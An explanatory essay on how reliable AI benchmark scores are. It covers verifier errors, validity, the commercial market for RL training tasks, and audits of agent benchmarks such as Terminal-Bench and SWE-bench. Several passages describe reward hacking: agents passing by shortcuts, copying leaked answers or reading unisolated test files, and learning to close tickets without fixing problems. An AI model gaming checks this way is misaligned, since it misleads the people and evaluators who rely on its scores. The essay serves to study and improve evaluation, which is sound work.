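# Benchmark Scores as Evidence of AI Capability, and the Pressures That Make Them Less Reliable

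## What a benchmark score has to show before it counts as evidence

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models, with a fixed set of problems, a rule for grading attempts and, usually, a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Developers publish scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and companies consult them when choosing a product. Older benchmarks mostly posed questions with a known answer, so grading meant comparing the model's answer with a key. Many current ones test agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and work toward a goal for minutes or hours. An agent's work changes the state of a computer, so someone has to write software that inspects the computer afterward and determines whether the agent completed the task.

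### One task, from instruction to score

Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of this type, gives agents tasks to complete at a computer's command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of each task. An instruction states the goal. An environment supplies an isolated computer with the files and programs the task needs. A verifier, here a set of automated tests, accepts or rejects the result. A reference solution, the task author's own working answer, shows that the task can be solved.

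*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) describes one of the more elaborate tasks written for Terminal-Bench. Ivan Bercovich, who wrote the task and later reviewed other people's, gave the agent a short instruction to install Windows XP in a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), create an administrator account with a given name, and leave the machine running at the login screen. The Windows XP installer normally needs a person to click through it, so the agent has to rebuild the installation disc around an answer file with dozens of settings that suppress every dialog box. If it misses one, the installer stops until someone clicks. Installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes of the two-hour limit Bercovich set. The agent has to judge from the growth of the virtual disk when installation has finished, then restart the machine without the disc.

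Bercovich found it hard to be sure that the task was working, and made the agent set up a remote view of the screen partly so that a person could watch. The verifier searches the virtual disk for the digital fingerprints of 12 specific Windows files, and takes a screenshot that must match reference images of the login screen by at least 85%. It also looks for an account picture that exists only if certain setup scripts ran successfully, as a sign that the named account is there. Each check covers a gap in the others, since system files can be on a disk that will not start, and a login screen does not prove that the right account exists.

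Even together, the checks are indirect. The account picture is a by-product of one way of creating the account, so an agent that created it another way might do the job and still fail. Bercovich's own guide advises authors to test outcomes and leave the method to the agent, but that is hard to do when the outcome is inside a second computer. The task never entered the official dataset because it took too long to run.

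For each accepted task, a program called a harness runs the model, gives it tools, limits its time and computing resources, and records its steps. When the attempt ends, the verifier produces a number. Harbor, the framework that now runs Terminal-Bench, requires every test script to write this number to a file, according to its documentation. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved, generally averaged over several passes through the whole set. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, notes that Terminal-Bench results measure a model together with its agent software, because the software can change the result.

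### The inferences behind a score

Suppose a company sees that a model scored 60% and decides to use it. That decision rests on a chain of inferences that educational testing has studied for decades. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) sets out the minimum chain described by Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, and it carries over to agents without much strain:

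- **Scoring:** the verifier passed, so the agent solved the task.
- **Generalization:** the agent solved these tasks, so the model can do tasks of this kind.
- **Extrapolation:** the model can do tasks of this kind, so it will do this work for me.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) borrows Kane's image of the argument from score to conclusion as a bridge, which can collapse if any one span fails. The steps in the argument fail for different reasons, and evidence for one gives little support to the next. For example, a verifier that grades every answer correctly does not show that the tasks resemble anyone's job.

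### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can score an attempt wrongly by accepting one that did not solve the task (a false pass) or by rejecting a correct solution (a false fail). Simple algebra gives the combined effect of these errors on a score.

Let *c* be the share of tasks that the model can really solve, *a* the false-pass rate among the tasks it does not solve, and *b* the false-fail rate among those it does. The solved tasks contribute *c*(1 − *b*) to the score, and the unsolved ones contribute (1 − *c*)*a*:

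observed score = *c*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *c*)*a*

| Model | Really solves (*c*) | False-pass rate (*a*) | False-fail rate (*b*) | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15% | 10% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 15% | 10% | 82.5% |
| C | 60% | 0% | 10% | 54% |
| D | 50% | 30% | 10% | 60% |

Model A's score is correct only by coincidence, because it loses six points to false fails and gains six from false passes. Model B loses nine points and gains one and a half, so the leaderboard shows a gap of 22.5 points when the true gap is 30. Rearranging the formula as *a* + *c*(1 − *a* − *b*) shows why the gap shrinks. With these error rates, 1 − *a* − *b* is 0.75, so every true difference shrinks to three quarters of its size. A model that can solve nothing scores 15%, and a perfect one scores 90%.

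Scores still rank models correctly if the error rates are the same for every model and *a* and *b* add up to less than one, but they can misrank models whose error rates differ. Model C solves 60% of the tasks and model D solves 50%, yet C scores six points lower because only D's score includes false passes.

There is good reason to expect these rates to differ between models. Many false passes come from reward hacking, in which a model passes by a shortcut without doing what the task asked. A flawed verifier makes that possible, but the model still has to take the shortcut, so *a* depends on the model's behaviour as well as on the tests. False fails can also differ between models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tasks from the evaluation group METR that told agents to reach a stated threshold, while the grading required them to exceed it. Models that followed the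 instruction scored worse than models that ignored it. Anthropic has an interest in this example because its own model, Claude, was among those that lost marks, but the mechanism is clear enough.

A model can also benefit from a defect by accident. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* relays an anecdote about a newer model that habitually capped the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. Once an Anthropic engineer fixed the fault, much of the newer model's apparent improvement disappeared. This is a single anecdote without figures, but it shows that a score can be misleading even when nobody has cheated.

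A reader who knows the error rates *a* and *b* can recover *c* as (score − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*), but these rates are seldom known. If *a* could be anywhere from 0 to 30% and *b* anywhere from 0 to 10%, a score of 60% is compatible with a true share between 43% and 67%. Running the benchmark more times does not narrow that range, because repetition averages out chance variation but does not change the verifier's error rates.

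### Why a low score can understate ability

The formula shows that verifier errors can lower a score as well as inflate it, though discussion of flawed benchmarks tends to focus on inflation. With a false-pass rate *a* of 15% and a false-fail rate *b* of 10%, any model that really solves more than 60% of the tasks scores lower than it should. If the verifier never gives a false pass, nothing offsets the points lost to false fails.

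The error can be large. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, and that a researcher then found several faults in the benchmark. The grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because the harness also changed, grading errors account for only part of the 53-point increase.

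Hidden requirements have the same effect. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests check only one location. Bercovich complains of tasks that agents fail because they put a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number. Such a task measures compliance with a format more than the skill that leaderboard readers have in mind. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is probably broken.

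A correct grade can still lead to a wrong conclusion about capability. An agent that runs out of time or memory should get a fail, but it might have succeeded with more of either. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six allocations of computing resources and found that scores differed by six percentage points between the most and least generous. Small increases in resources mainly prevented spurious crashes, while large ones let agents solve problems they had not solved before, so there is no obviously neutral setting. In response, Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave every task an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed a cap on output length. A refusal may be a drawback for a user, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

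### From solved tasks to an ability

Even if the verifier makes no mistakes, generalizing from a score to fresh problems of the same type needs support. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this generalization: the test problems are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one population, and there are enough of them.

Agent benchmarks have trouble meeting the requirements that test tasks be independent of training, randomly sampled and numerous. Contamination, a model's exposure in training to a benchmark's problems or answers, removes that independence. Tasks are mostly not sampled at random, since volunteers propose them and reviewers choose among them, partly for difficulty. The sets are also small. Even if the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 were a true random sample, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of roughly ten points on either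 side. The margin on a difference between two models can be smaller, because both attempt the same tasks, but gaps of two or three points deserve little weight.

Meeting the conditions would support a claim about more tasks made in the same way. People usually want to make a broader claim, such as that a model is good at system administration or that it can reason. That requires construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats construct validity as covering several more specific properties. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) keeps some of those properties separate, but the difference is mostly in how the papers classify them. Both papers tie validity to the claim somebody draws from a test. *Measurement to Meaning* quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach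 and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, high marks on olympiad mathematics may be decent evidence that a model can handle a linear algebra textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not show that a model can calculate with more awkward numbers.

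A benchmark has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability. Terminal-Bench published results for six models on versions 2.1 and 3.0, and the two versions rank them similarly. Anthropic's Fable 5 leads both, while Grok 4.5 drops from second to fourth. The rank correlation is about 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. That is mildly reassuring, but six models is a small sample and one team built both versions, so some of the agreement may come from how that team designs tasks.

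The same results show how little the level of a score means by itself. Fable 5 passed 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 but 33.8% in version 3.0, because the tasks had got harder. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* separates two uses of a benchmark for this reason. A benchmark used as a compass only has to put models in roughly the right order. One used as a certificate has to show that a model is good enough for some purpose, so the level of the score must be meaningful, and evidence that the benchmark orders models correctly does not establish that.

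Criterion validity is how well a score predicts something outside the test that people already accept as a standard. Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a graduate-level science quiz, and ask whether a model that scores higher on it also does better on a doctoral qualifying exam. This form of validity comes closest of the three to what a buyer wants to know, and checking it requires results from outside the benchmark.

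### From an ability to a job

Extrapolation applies a test result to real work, where almost everything may differ. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes comparing the two settings on five points: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. For instance, a developer tests a bare model, while a law firm buys a product that adds a search engine, standing instructions and a lawyer who reviews the drafts. Calling both "the model" hides the fact that the object has changed.

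Reynolds uses an invented case to show how two accurate findings can fail to establish that a product is reliable. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. But the product also overlooks a controlling case on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, so one in five final memos is defective. The benchmark did not test search, and the review study counted only fabricated citations.

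A subtler failure can occur even when the studies match on all five points. Suppose that benchmark scores predict how many drafts contain defects, and that reviewers catch 90% of the defects on average. Write *B* for the benchmark score, *D* for the state of the draft and *Z* for the state of the final work. Forecasting final quality from these figures requires P(*Z* | *D*, *B*), the chance of a good or bad result given both the draft and the score, but the review study supplies only P(*Z* | *D*). The two probabilities can differ when the kind of defect varies with the score. For example, high-scoring systems might mostly leave things out, which reviewers are more likely to miss, while low-scoring ones invent citations that any reviewer would spot. The 90% average would then overstate how well review works for the highest-scoring systems.

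A benchmark's tasks also need to represent the work it is meant to measure. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in earlier terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers really do, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine work. *TerminalWorld* introduces a rival benchmark and so has a reason to find fault, but Bercovich, who is involved in Terminal-Bench, also wants more tasks taken from problems that somebody actually had to solve.

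Reliability also matters, because a score is an average over attempts and many jobs need success every time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

A buyer can avoid much of this by testing the product on its own work. The law firm in Reynolds's example could run the product on a sample of its requests and count the defects left after review. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study takes the place of the inference from the benchmark rather than confirming it. If the firm tests only one product, the benchmark score is the same for every request and cannot explain which ones go wrong. To learn whether the score predicts anything about its own work, the firm would have to try several systems on the same requests and see whether those with higher scores produced fewer defects.

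## Prices, contracts and interviews: does the market cut review short?

Checking whether a verifier works takes time and expertise, both of which cost money. Volunteers propose tasks for Terminal-Bench, but a fast-growing industry now writes tasks for sale, mostly to AI developers. Bercovich claims that as this market grows, so does the pressure to ship tasks quickly, often without adversarial review (trying to pass a task's verifier without solving the task). Mechanize, a company that sells tasks, instead predicts that buyers will pay more for quality because bad tasks waste expensive computing.

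### Who makes tasks and who buys them

Most buyers want tasks for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to favour whatever scored well. The industry sells these tasks as RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with graded tasks. An RL environment has the same components as a benchmark task, so a buyer can use it to train a model or to test one. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes one maker whose environments do both, and whose investors include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A buyer who wants both uses has to keep the test tasks out of training to avoid contamination.

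In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies set up to sell environments. Almost all are young, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some copy shopping or delivery websites so that agents can practise on them, while others, including Mechanize, write software engineering tasks. Larger data vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which already hired lawyers, doctors and programmers to write and grade material for AI developers, now sell environments too.

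Developers also build environments in-house, which avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer, that OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and that individual research teams do much of Google DeepMind's buying. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms.

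### What a task costs

The most detailed price information comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people from environment start-ups, leading AI developers and newer model companies for Epoch AI's newsletter around the start of 2026. Nine answered in calls and nine in writing. Several put the usual price of a task between $200 and $2,000. One founder said $20,000 would be rare but possible, and that figure came up for especially complex software engineering tasks.

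Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. A researcher at one of the newer model companies had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At $1,000 a task, a $500,000 contract would buy 500 tasks if it covered nothing else, and each task's verifier would need to be checked. The simulated software can cost more than the tasks that run in it. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000.

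Two founders independently said that a customer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use. Secrecy matters to these buyers. Kourabi and Patel report that after Meta invested in the data vendor Scale AI in 2025, several rival developers mostly stopped using Scale so that Meta could not see what data they wanted. Exclusivity probably also weakens quality control, because only one customer can notice a faulty verifier.

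Training accounts for most of the demand. An employee at one start-up guessed that the company received 10 to 20 times as many requests for training environments as for benchmarks, which would make benchmarks 5% to 9% of the total. Interviewees agreed more widely about what limits growth. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up "the number one bottleneck", and another said that the difficulty of producing enough good tasks held back revenue. Sellers have an interest in describing quality as scarce, but researchers on the buying side made similar complaints.

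Spending has grown since then, although the public figures mix environments with other products. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *本周AI项目推荐｜智能知识、Copula Lab、UniPat…谁在给中国模型造后训练数据与考场？* (黄, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the vendor Handshake estimated that several leading developers each spent close to $1 billion a year on human data, a broader category. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and 91% of it came from AI model developers, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) described in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

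Investors expect more growth. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its value a year before. Developers still spend far more on computing than on tasks. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion a year on environments, that would be about 2.5% of its computing bill at that rate.

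### Why a vendor might skip review

Bercovich asserts a link between market growth and hasty review but gives no data on prices, deadlines or hours of checking. The interviews show how such a link could arise. Vendors commonly charge by the task, so a team that spends longer on each task earns less for its time unless the buyer pays extra for checking. Buyers have little reason to pay extra when a weak verifier looks much like a sound one until models have run against it. One founder told Barber and Denain that testing for reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

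People who can supervise this work are also hard to find. The same interviews suggest that vendors can recruit specialists in law or finance fairly easily, but struggle to manage them and check their work. One researcher worried about contractors secretly using a language model to write their tasks. In TMTPost's October 2026 interview *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, Yunzhong He, who leads research on training and evaluation at Scale AI, says that full-time staff are more capable but produce less, while a crowd of contractors is more flexible but of uncertain quality. Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, so it would have to fund extra hours of review from the remaining third or raise its prices.

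A vendor profits by skipping review when *r* is greater than *d* × *L*, where *r* is the cost of reviewing a task, *d* is how much skipping review raises the chance that the buyer discovers a serious flaw, and *L* is what a discovery costs the vendor in refunds and lost business. If review costs $300 and skipping it raises the risk of discovery by ten percentage points, skipping is profitable only if a discovery costs less than $3,000. A buyer who just refuses to pay for a $1,000 task imposes a smaller loss than that, but one who cancels a contract worth $500,000 a quarter imposes a much larger one.

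Commercial haste cannot fully explain bad tasks, even on Bercovich's account. The guide draws on reviewing volunteers' submissions to Terminal-Bench, and Bercovich mainly blames people's habit of writing benchmark tasks the way they write prompts, trying to help the model succeed. Someone with that habit could write a poor verifier even without a deadline. Some of the faults the guide describes, such as instructions pasted straight from a language model, do suggest haste, but unpaid contributors can be in a hurry too.

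### The argument that buyers will pay for quality

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) make the case for Mechanize in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They start by estimating the cost of the computing that a training task uses. They put it at about $15 per million tokens (the small units of text that a model produces), the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, because developers who used computing for training gave up the revenue from selling it to customers.

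In Erdil and colleagues' experience, a single attempt at an advanced training task already used about 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI had found that attempts were getting about five times longer each year, so Erdil and colleagues projected 500,000 tokens per attempt within a year, which would cost $7.50. DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on groups of 64 attempts at each problem. At that group size, one training run would cost $480 per task. Developers reuse tasks across experiments and final runs, and with an assumed five uses the total is $2,400 per task.

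The result depends heavily on the inputs. The first two rows below use their own assumptions, and the third shows the result if the computing were really worth a third as much.

| Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | Cost of 64 attempts | Cost over five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (2025) | $15 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 (projected) | $15 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 (cheaper computing) | $5 | $160 | $800 |

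They infer from the middle row that spending only $100 on a task that will consume $2,400 of computing would make little sense. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and turn away from mass-produced ones. Mechanize sells carefully made software engineering tasks, so it would benefit if buyers believed this.

The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only the amount at stake, not how much a higher price improves quality. Suppose thorough review adds $500 to the price of a task, and a bad task wastes all $2,400 of its computing but does no other harm. The review then pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a bad task by at least 21 percentage points. If only $800 were at stake, the reduction would have to be more than 60 points. A vendor whose tasks are already mostly fine would find it hard to justify the extra charge on these grounds.

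The prediction about prices came due in August 2026, and it is hard to say whether it came true. Halfway through the year, Barber and Denain reported a range of $200 to $2,000. That range starts below the $500 that Erdil and colleagues already considered the sensible minimum, and it ends below a few thousand dollars. Later figures from China, in 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), are about $150 to $440 for a record of a user's actions and about $1,500 for a full recording of someone doing a piece of work. These prices are for recordings rather than tasks with verifiers, so the comparison is loose.

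### What buyers do with bad tasks

A bad task can also teach a model the wrong behaviour, as well as wasting the computing used on it. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, gives examples and draws on experience of reinforcement learning on Gemini, Google's family of models. In one, a simulated help desk rewards an agent whenever a ticket's status changes to resolved, so the agent learns to close tickets whether or not the customer still has the problem. In another, a simulated sales database returns outdated records when it is busy. The agent makes a sensible decision based on those records, loses marks for it, and learns to avoid the correct procedure.

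Auriel W says that such faults are very common and can ruin a training run and force researchers to throw the vendor's work away. This supports Mechanize's view that buyers have strong reasons to care about quality. It also supports Bercovich, because vendors shipped the faulty environments anyway and buyers sometimes found out only after training on them. Auriel W is only one practitioner and gives no count of how many environments fail, though a researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain complained just as bluntly about buggy website copies.

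Buyers seem to be getting stricter. 硅星人 reports that AI developers have begun to calculate the return on each purchase and to run ablations, in which they train with and without a dataset and compare the results. Some have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor. In the earlier arithmetic, blacklisting makes *L* very large for a start-up with three customers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic also makes vendors build on specified technical frameworks in most domains. That should prevent some crashes, but it would not stop an author from testing for the wrong thing.

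Training therefore gives buyers a reason to check tasks and a way to do it. This check probably catches gross faults better than subtle ones. Training with a verifier that accepts a few bad attempts may still improve the model on balance, so a dataset can do well in an ablation even if its verifiers would be too lax for a benchmark.

### Who pays for a flawed benchmark

Public benchmarks lack most of this discipline. Researchers, customers and investors rely on the scores, but they did not buy the tasks, so they cannot withhold payment if the tasks are bad. Many see only the leaderboard. If a false pass raises a model's score by two points and a company picks the wrong product as a result, the company bears the cost and will probably never trace the mistake to a verifier.

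The developers who run these benchmarks are better placed to find errors in them, but they have more reason to look when their own model scores badly than when it scores well. Anthropic's researcher found the faults in CORE-Bench after a Claude model had done poorly on it.

Developers do sometimes check benchmarks anyway. OpenAI recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation in July, saying that almost 30% of its tests were broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Scale AI had made the benchmark, so experience in selling data evidently didn't guarantee sound tasks. The audit was useful, but others could have relied on the recommendation during the five months before OpenAI withdrew it.

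Benchmark authors have reputations to protect. Bercovich warns that they lose credibility when someone shows that a popular benchmark is hackable, and that papers which used it as evidence suffer too. Vendors may also carry over good habits from their training business. Foody says Mercor uses the same experts and evaluation methods for AI developers and for other companies. Neither safeguard is as immediate as the risk that a customer will refuse the next order.

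Comparing defect rates among tasks with different prices, deadlines or hours of review would test both arguments directly, but Bercovich does not make that comparison, and neither do Erdil and colleagues or Barber and Denain. Judging by incentives alone, hasty review seems a more serious danger for public benchmarks than for training tasks that a vendor hopes to keep selling to the same few customers. The prices and interviews cannot show how many defects hasty review causes.

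### Benchmark makers with something to sell

Some firms write a public test and also sell material to prepare for it. Mercor publishes APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, and its *Off-the-shelf data* advertises 2,620 training tasks under the same name. It also advertises 10,000 tasks for Mercor's expansion of Terminal-Bench and 12,000 for its extension of SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so a customer could train on more than a hundred similar tasks for every one in the test.

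*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026), a paper from Mercor, reports an experiment with such training. The company Applied Compute trained an open model, GLM 4.6, on 874 Mercor tasks and then tested it on the 480 tasks of APEX-Agents. No task or simulated workplace appeared in both sets. Before training, the model fully solved 3.8% of the benchmark tasks, or about 18, on its first attempt. Training nearly doubled that share overall and tripled the share solved in corporate law.

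The model never saw the test, so this was not contamination in the strict sense. It may have become better at professional work. In one example, it started checking a company's payments against the tax code, where it had previously taken the documents at face value. It may also have learned what Mercor's experts like to see in an answer. Foody and colleagues report results only on Mercor's own benchmark, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations, though a test written by somebody else would help.

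Mercor says on its leaderboard page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, that it keeps the full task set private so that nobody can train on it. In January, however, Foody and colleagues had invited readers to download the dataset. The page also advertises training data from the same network of experts, which a developer could buy to try to improve its ranking.

Yunzhong He acknowledges the same tension at Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. In the TMTPost interview, he says that the data that improves a model is closely tied to how a leaderboard tests it, and that mass-producing data similar to the test leads to "bench-maxxing", or chasing scores for their own sake. Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher who works on another benchmark, is less worried. Sun thinks coding models improved quickly partly because developers competed on so many coding benchmarks, and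 that chasing a score is useful if the tasks are worth doing. This is a fair defence of training toward a benchmark when the tasks are good, but such training makes the score weaker evidence about work the training did not cover.

Other evaluators earn money from the companies whose models they rank. LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, asks the public to compare models' answers and ranks the models by the votes. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). The company launched its paid evaluation service in September 2025 (The Next Web, 2026), and Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. Paying for an evaluation is different from paying for a rank, but the firm would lose a lot if its biggest customers stopped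 trusting or liking its results.

Nonprofits have fewer such ties, but some still have them. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and says most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations. It also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including model evaluations. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Its policy is to consider, before accepting a project, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

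One of those projects led to a public apology. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside for independent testing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Tamay Besiroglu, who was then at Epoch and later co-wrote the Mechanize argument, wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for transparency. Access to the answers does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but readers of the first FrontierMath scores could not take that possibility into account.

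METR is more financially independent of AI companies. It relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free model access from those companies for its evaluations and research. Buying that access would be expensive, and METR needs the companies' cooperation to examine models before release.

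## Reading the tasks: what reviewers and audits find

Prices and incentives suggest where bad tasks are likely, but counting them requires reading the tasks. A reviewer reads the instruction, verifier and reference solution together to check whether a correct solution could fail or a wrong one could pass. Since 2024, several teams have reviewed widely used benchmarks this way, increasingly using a language model for the first reading.

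### A catalogue of bad tasks

Bercovich describes recurring faults in submissions to Terminal-Bench. Some make the verifier give the wrong result, while others leave the grade correct but change which ability it measures.

The most common flaw is an instruction that the author got from a language model and submitted more or less unedited. Such text is long and repetitive, and tends to coach the agent toward the answer. An agent that passes has solved the task, but it may have done so only by following hints, and the author wanted to know whether it could find the approach alone. Authors who write their own instructions often make a similar mistake. They prescribe steps instead of describing the result they want, so the task tests whether the agent can follow instructions.

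Long instructions also cause grading errors. Any sentence may add a requirement that the tests never check, so an agent can ignore it and pass, or an ambiguity that leads a careful agent to build something the tests reject. Bercovich admits to disliking prescriptive instructions more than the typical Terminal-Bench reviewer.

Some tasks, like the one that rejects a dollar sign, are hard only because of their output format. If the instruction specified the format, the fail is correct, but the task tests the wrong ability. If it didn't, the result is a false fail.

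Hidden knowledge also causes false fails. A task's author knows the answer and can build that knowledge into the reference solution without noticing. Bercovich gives the example of a task about processing invoices that contain typos. The author's solution matches similar spellings by a rule that happens to catch the planted typos, but an agent could choose an equally sensible rule and miss some of them. The reference solution passes, so running it does not expose the problem. Bercovich instead reads the solution to see whether it investigates the system before fixing it. A solution that goes straight to the fix probably relies on something the agent was never told.

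Tests that check the wrong thing can fail correct solutions or pass incorrect ones. Bercovich has seen tests that require a software library the instruction never mentioned, which fail solutions that use a different one. A test that uses only the example in the instruction can pass a program that works on nothing else. One task was to set Linux permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. Some of its tests attempted the operations as different users, which checked the goal directly. Others inspected the permission settings and could reject an unusual arrangement that worked.

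Random variation makes good tests harder to write. Bercovich wrote a task in which the agent trains a model of word meanings, and the standard test is whether "king" comes up when the model subtracts "woman" from "queen" and adds "man". Over 25 runs, "king" ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th. A test that required a place in the top ten would have failed some sound models by chance.

Leaked answers cause false passes. The agent can usually read anything the task author copied into the environment while building it, whereas files in the designated tests folder are added just before grading. If the author puts the expected answer in the environment instead of the tests folder, the agent can copy it.

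Bercovich gives a count only for reward hacking, which could earn a pass on over 15% of tasks in an audit of five public benchmarks. The rest of the catalogue comes from experience, and a reviewer probably remembers the striking cases best.

### Ten benchmarks and one checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist based on 17 agent benchmarks, previously reported problems and their own experience. They chose benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won academic awards. The checklist separates task validity from outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. It has outcome validity when the verifier passes every successful attempt and no others.

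They then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. All ten had gaps in the reporting of results, and eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design. Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments to find out how much some of the flaws mattered.

| Benchmark | Design mistake | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | Some airline requests are impossible on purpose, and leaving the records unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks |
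| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The test files are not isolated from the agent | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Tasks depend on live websites that changed after release | Performance on browser tasks understated by 28 points |

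The table includes both possible and observed effects. The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are scores that an agent with no relevant ability could get, and they give little indication of how much the benchmarks' flaws inflate an ordinary agent's score. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that an AI system wrote, and the OSWorld figure comes from testing an agent, so both describe errors that occurred.

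OSWorld also shows that a carefully reviewed task can later stop working. Of the 46 problems in its browser section, 13 had broken because of website redesigns.

Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the verifier searched a log for a telltale command but did not check that the command had run. This mistake had overstated performance by 32.5 points. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the correction.

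### What three reviewers per task missed

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real programming projects. Each task starts with a bug report or feature request that developers have since resolved. The model is given the report and the code as it was before the developers' change. The verifier then runs tests that the developers wrote to check that particular change, so it may reject other good solutions.

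OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an effort to remove such tasks. 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its reviewers saw a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of them, and chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers rated whether the report was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They had no separate rating for tests that accept bad solutions, though they could mention such tests in a comment box, so they were mainly looking for false fails.

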